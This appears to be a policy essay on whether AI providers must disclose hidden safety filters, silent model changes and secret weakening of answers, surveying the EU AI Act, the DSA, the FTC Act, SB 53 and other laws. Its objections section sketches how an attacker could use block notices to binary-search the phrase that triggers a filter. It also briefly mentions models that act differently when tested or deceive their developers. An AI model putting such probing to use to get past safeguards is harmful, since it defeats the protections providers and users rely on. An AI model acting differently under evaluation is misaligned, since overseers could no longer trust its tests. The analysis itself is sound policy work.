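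Microsoft's Azure service is unusual in reporting when a filter fails to run. If the filter is down or too slow, Azure returns the answer anyway with the message "The contents are not filtered", according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. A deployer can therefore distinguish a filter failure from a change in the model.

All these signals describe the provider's own policies. The web has a code for blocks ordered by someone else. *An HTTP Status Code to Report Legal Obstacles* (Bray, 2016) defined HTTP 451, which a server sends when it denies access because of a legal demand. The response should identify who made the demand, the law behind it, and the people and material it covers. It should also include a "blocked-by" header that identifies the party carrying out the block, which might be an internet company between the user and the site.

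Model APIs lack an equivalent of that header and would benefit from one. When a request passes through a gateway to a provider, a field naming the blocking party would spare users the hundreds of probes otherwise needed to identify it. A dishonest gateway could forge or remove the field, so it would help mainly with honest ones. HTTP 451 would also have suited the Chinese services that filter because of legal duties, but Bray warns that users can't rely on the code, since some authorities may forbid a server to reveal the demand. The code also doesn't fit a safeguard that the provider adopted voluntarily, even if it looks like censorship to the person it blocks.

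### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act comes closest to giving deployers a right to disclosure. It uses "downstream provider" for a company that builds a product on someone else's model and reserves "deployer" for organisations that use a finished AI system.

*Article 53* of the EU AI Act requires a company that provides a general-purpose model to give downstream providers documentation and keep it up to date. The documentation must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. This duty doesn't override trade secrets. It also doesn't apply to open-weight models under a free licence, unless the Act treats them as posing systemic risks.

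The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets out the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policies, its release date, the versions of relevant software, its architecture and its licence. The code-review company would want to know three things, and the list settles none of them:

- On filters, an acceptable use policy tells the company which uses are forbidden. It needn't reveal that a classifier reads every request or what happens to the ones it flags.
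- On silent changes, the provider has to update its documentation, but neither text requires it to announce a change or sets a deadline.
- On targeted weakening, the company has a decent argument that an account of the model's limitations is incomplete without it. The provider could answer that the limitation belongs to software around the model, or that the details are confidential.

The argument about weakening seems strong enough to rule out complete silence. It probably wouldn't have required Anthropic to disclose more than it did in June, since one passage in a long system card described the limit on AI development. It is even less likely to require a notice with each answer.

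The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and signing it gives a provider a recognised way to show that it complies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025. Its documentation form includes a unique identifier for the model, a list of its public versions and evidence of its authenticity, according to Dastra's *Model Documentation Form*. Signatories should give downstream providers the part of the form meant for them without being asked, as IBF Solutions' *Model Documentation Form* notes, whereas regulators have to ask.

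More usefully, signatories promise to give downstream providers further information they need to understand the model, normally within 14 days of a request. The code-review company could therefore ask in writing whether any safeguard alters answers about exploits without labelling the change as a refusal. The provider might still refuse to answer, citing confidentiality, but a written reply would be worth having because a false one would be hard to explain later.

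Signatories also accept, in ETO AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, that they may need to take technological developments into account to keep the information useful. A downstream provider could cite this when asking to be told about filter changes, but the request would have little force because the same sentence states that signatories needn't exceed their commitments.

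Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Downstream providers can complain through a channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Complaints are confidential but not anonymous. The company must explain why it counts as a downstream provider, give reasons for its complaint and supply enough information for the Commission to assess it. That could be difficult with hidden interference because the best evidence is on the provider's servers, but results from frozen test requests would help.

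If the European Commission investigates, it can see far more than any customer. *Article 92* lets it evaluate a model when other information isn't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the access it may demand, including the weights, the hosting infrastructure and anything the provider's employees can reach. Investigators may also inspect and change the system's state while they use the model. They could in principle run the same request with a safeguard on and off, a controlled comparison that outsiders can't make with a closed model.

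The Commission can also order the provider to disable logging that would record the evaluation, which makes it harder for the provider to recognise a test and behave better during it. If a downstream provider's complaint led to formal proceedings, the Commission must let the downstream provider give its views before deciding to close them.

These powers, though, exist so that officials can check whether providers meet their obligations under the Act, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The Act doesn't require a notice for each filtered request, so the Commission could discover exactly how a hidden filter works and still find no breach.

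### Laws written for other purposes

Several other laws deal with similar secrecy, but most protect somebody other than an API customer or concern a different danger.

| Law | Whom it protects or informs | Filter | Silent change | Targeted weakening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | People whose posts or accounts a host restricts | Reasons for each restriction | No | Yes, if the host quietly hides or demotes a post |
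| EU Digital Content Directive | Consumers | If the trader adds it during the contract | Yes | If the trader adds it during the contract |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Customers, including small businesses | If the seller misleads them | If the seller misleads them | If the seller misleads them |
| US Executive Order 14319 | Federal agencies that buy language models | If it encodes ideological judgments | No general duty | If it encodes ideological judgments |
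| California's SB 53 | The public and state officials | General restrictions on use | Substantially modified frontier models | No direct duty |
| New York's RAISE Act | The public and state officials | Much as in California | Much as in California | No direct duty |

Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a hosting service that restricts a user's content as illegal or against its terms must give that user a statement of reasons. The statement must cover the facts, the rule, any use of automated tools and the ways to appeal. The duty extends to "shadow banning", where a platform makes a post harder to find without telling its author. Shadow banning is the nearest legal counterpart to a weakened answer. But Article 17 probably doesn't cover an ordinary API answer, because hosting means storing information that a user supplied, and a model API mainly generates new text. It could cover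 a custom assistant that a user publishes in a provider's store.

The Digital Content Directive limits how a trader can change a digital service during a contract. If a change goes beyond what is needed to keep the service in working order, the contract must allow it and give a valid reason for it, and the trader must tell the consumer clearly. If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the consumer is entitled to advance notice and can usually end the contract within 30 days.

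The directive protects individuals acting outside their trade, so it would help someone who pays for a chatbot at home but not a company that buys API access, unless national law goes further. A deployer that sells a homework tool to families may therefore have to warn them of a change for the worse, even though the directive doesn't require the provider that made the change to warn the deployer. The directive does let a trader seek redress from the business further up the supply chain that caused the fault, on terms set by national law. A safeguard in place from the first day of the contract isn't a modification, but it could still make the service fail to match its description.

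Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in American commerce, including those by AI companies. The commission's policy on deception covers statements or omissions that are likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the purchase. A reseller that advertises a flagship model but serves a cheaper one easily fits that description, as would a provider that promised a fixed snapshot and knowingly replaced the weights.

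A hidden limit is a harder case, because a company may stay silent about many things without deceiving anyone. Silence becomes deceptive when it makes another statement a half-truth. A company comes close to this when it promises in a launch post to give notice of every intervention in three areas, but omits a fourth where it will intervene without notice. The company could point to its system card, but the commission has long held that fine print doesn't necessarily correct a misleading headline. Customers can only complain to the commission, not sue under Section 5, though many state laws allow similar lawsuits.

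The federal government also influences providers through its purchasing. Executive Order 14319, issued in July 2025, tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A vendor may not intentionally build partisan judgments into the output unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. It can show its neutrality by disclosing a system prompt, a specification or evaluations, and does not have to hand over the weights. December 2025 guidance from the White House budget office asks agencies to obtain at least an acceptable use policy, a model or system card, and a way for users to report bad output.

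These rules would cover a hidden instruction to slant answers about politics, but not one to be vague about exploits. They apply only to vendors that sell to the government, but they set a useful precedent by treating the system prompt as something a customer might reasonably ask to see. Forrester similarly advises private buyers to require precise disclosure of models and guardrails in new contracts. A bank can probably get such a clause, but a three-person startup that pays by credit card can't.

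California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version, including the general restrictions on its use. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, including cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. The law's list of incidents does not include a developer deceiving customers about the quality of an answer.

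New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

When a deployer buys API access, only the AI Act and deception law impose duties on the provider that could cover hidden interference. The AI Act requires the provider to describe its model, and deception law requires it to avoid misleading people. The Digital Services Act and the Digital Content Directive are mostly examples of what a stronger duty might look like.

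### Four levels of disclosure

A legislator who wanted to close the gap could require one or more of the following:

1. General policy: the provider publishes the subjects that its safeguards cover and whether they block, reroute or weaken.
2. Notice of change: the provider publishes a dated entry whenever it deliberately changes the model, its hidden instructions, its filters, its routing or its default settings.
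3. Notice per request: the provider marks each response that a safeguard has affected.
4. Confidential report: the provider gives a regulator or an independent auditor the details it keeps from customers.

The simplest argument for a duty to disclose is that customers need the information to make an informed choice. For example, a company that sells security reviews needs to know whether a provider filters questions about exploits before choosing that provider. A general policy is enough for that initial choice, but the company also needs notices of change to judge whether the provider is still a good choice.

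Correcting mistakes requires a notice for each request that a filter affects. A customer who knows only from a general policy that a filter exists may suspect it whenever an answer is poor. With such notices, the customer can appeal against the right decision, or stop blaming the filter for the model's own errors.

Researchers need the same detail, because they can't exclude secretly weakened answers from a score if they don't know which ones they are. This especially affects medical and security researchers, whose studies use the kinds of questions that filters are built to catch.

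The argument from competition is more speculative. The large providers sell coding tools that compete with their own customers' products, and a hidden filter would be a convenient way to make a rival's product slightly worse. There is no evidence that any provider has done this, but a deployer who depends on a competitor can't rule it out without notices or an audit. Under a disclosure duty, providers could still refuse to help a rival, but they would have to do so openly, so that the rival could switch to another provider.

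### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that notices help attackers. Suppose a filter reacts to one phrase among 1,000 in a long prompt. If every block is visible, an attacker can delete half the phrases, see whether the block disappears, and repeat. This finds the phrase in about ten requests, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If the provider instead weakens the answer without a notice, the attacker has to compare the quality of many answers at every step. Using the earlier figure of 36 answers on each side, ten steps require about 720 answers. Both searches would be harder against real classifiers, which judge the whole text, but secrecy does slow the search.

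Keeping interference secret does little to slow its discovery by the attackers who matter most. A determined attacker can send 720 requests, and one who wants a working exploit can run the code to see whether it works. Honest customers aren't running a search and have no comparable way to find out about the interference.

Delaying the notices by a day would do little to stop an attacker, who could prepare ten versions of the prompt in advance and send them all at once. Each version would contain a different half of the phrases, chosen so that the pattern of blocks shows which phrase caused them. Attackers learn much less from a monthly total for each category, but a researcher can't use a total to remove the affected answers from an experiment. Attackers learn almost nothing from a general policy, since they can already guess that a provider filters bomb recipes, and nothing from a confidential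 report unless it leaks.

Trade secrets are a weaker objection. A provider can disclose that a classifier acted without revealing its weights or its list of examples. Anthropic and Azure already return a category, apparently without revealing much to competitors. The objection is stronger against notices of change, because a detailed entry about a new serving method could help a rival. The provider can instead publish the date and the part of the system it changed, and leave the method for the confidential report. The AI Act and SB 53 already make allowances of this kind.

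The cost of disclosure depends on the level required. A provider that already labels its refusals would spend almost nothing extra if it were required to keep doing so. Notices of change could be expensive, since a large service may alter its software many times a week, and most of those changes don't matter to anyone. Requiring notice only above some threshold of effect, such as a 5% fall in a benchmark, would reduce the number of notices, but providers often don't know the effect in advance. Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code in April and discovered only later that it had lowered the score on one of its tests by 3%, which would have been too small a drop to require notice under a 5% threshold.

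A better rule would base disclosure on the kind of change. The provider would log every deliberate change to the weights, hidden instructions, filters, routing rules and defaults, but could leave out routine maintenance. Because a provider can't log a bug before finding it, the rule could require it to report bugs once it had confirmed them. A promise like Google's, to leave the filters unchanged for the life of a model version, would make that part of the log unnecessary.

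Large numbers of notices are a problem when people have to read them. Platforms have sent the EU's public database billions of statements of reasons under the Digital Services Act, and hardly anyone could read even a small sample with care. With an API, software reads the notices. If a safeguard acts on 0.03% of requests, a deployer that sends a million a month receives about 300 notices, which it can count and group automatically. The deployer then has to decide what to show its own users, most of whom will need only a one-line notice when a weaker model has answered.

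A less familiar objection is that a duty to disclose could create false confidence. Customers would treat a missing label as proof that the provider had not intervened, and a dishonest provider could exploit that trust. This is the best argument for confidential reports, because someone with access to the servers has to check that the labels are complete. An auditor could compare the provider's internal record of interventions with the labels it sent, and work out how often a safeguard had acted on harmless requests. These records probably exist, at least for a while. Forrester reports that Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, so an auditor would have to act quickly or require the company to keep more.

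Confidential reports are risky if they go only to a government, which might want to use the same mechanisms itself. An independent auditor with a duty to publish at least the number and general purpose of hidden safeguards would reduce that risk. Confidential reports also don't directly help the deployer, who still doesn't know why the model gave a bad answer.

The case for a legal duty to disclose is therefore strongest for blocks and reroutes. The large providers already report most of them, so a law requiring a label on the response would require little extra work and would mainly stop providers from ending this reporting. The law should also require the label to give a reason more specific than "other" and require gateways to pass the label on.

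Weakening is the harder case, because labelling it defeats most of the purpose of secrecy. But the provider can nearly always withhold the same help with an open refusal or a visible fallback, so a general ban on unlabelled weakening would be reasonable. There might be an exception for an attack in progress, where disclosure would warn the attacker. The exception should cover only named accounts and expire after a fixed time. The provider should have to include any use of the exception in a confidential report and notify any customer affected by mistake. A safeguard that applies to everyone who asks about a subject wouldn't qualify.

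Such a ban would be hard to enforce from outside, since weakening a model in a narrow area leaves almost no trace in its answers, so enforcement would depend heavily on employees. SB 53 protects certain staff who report catastrophic risks, and the European Commission runs an anonymous channel for people who work with AI providers to report violations that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust. Both might exclude an engineer who knew that customers were secretly getting worse answers about database design. A law requiring disclosure would need to protect that engineer as well.
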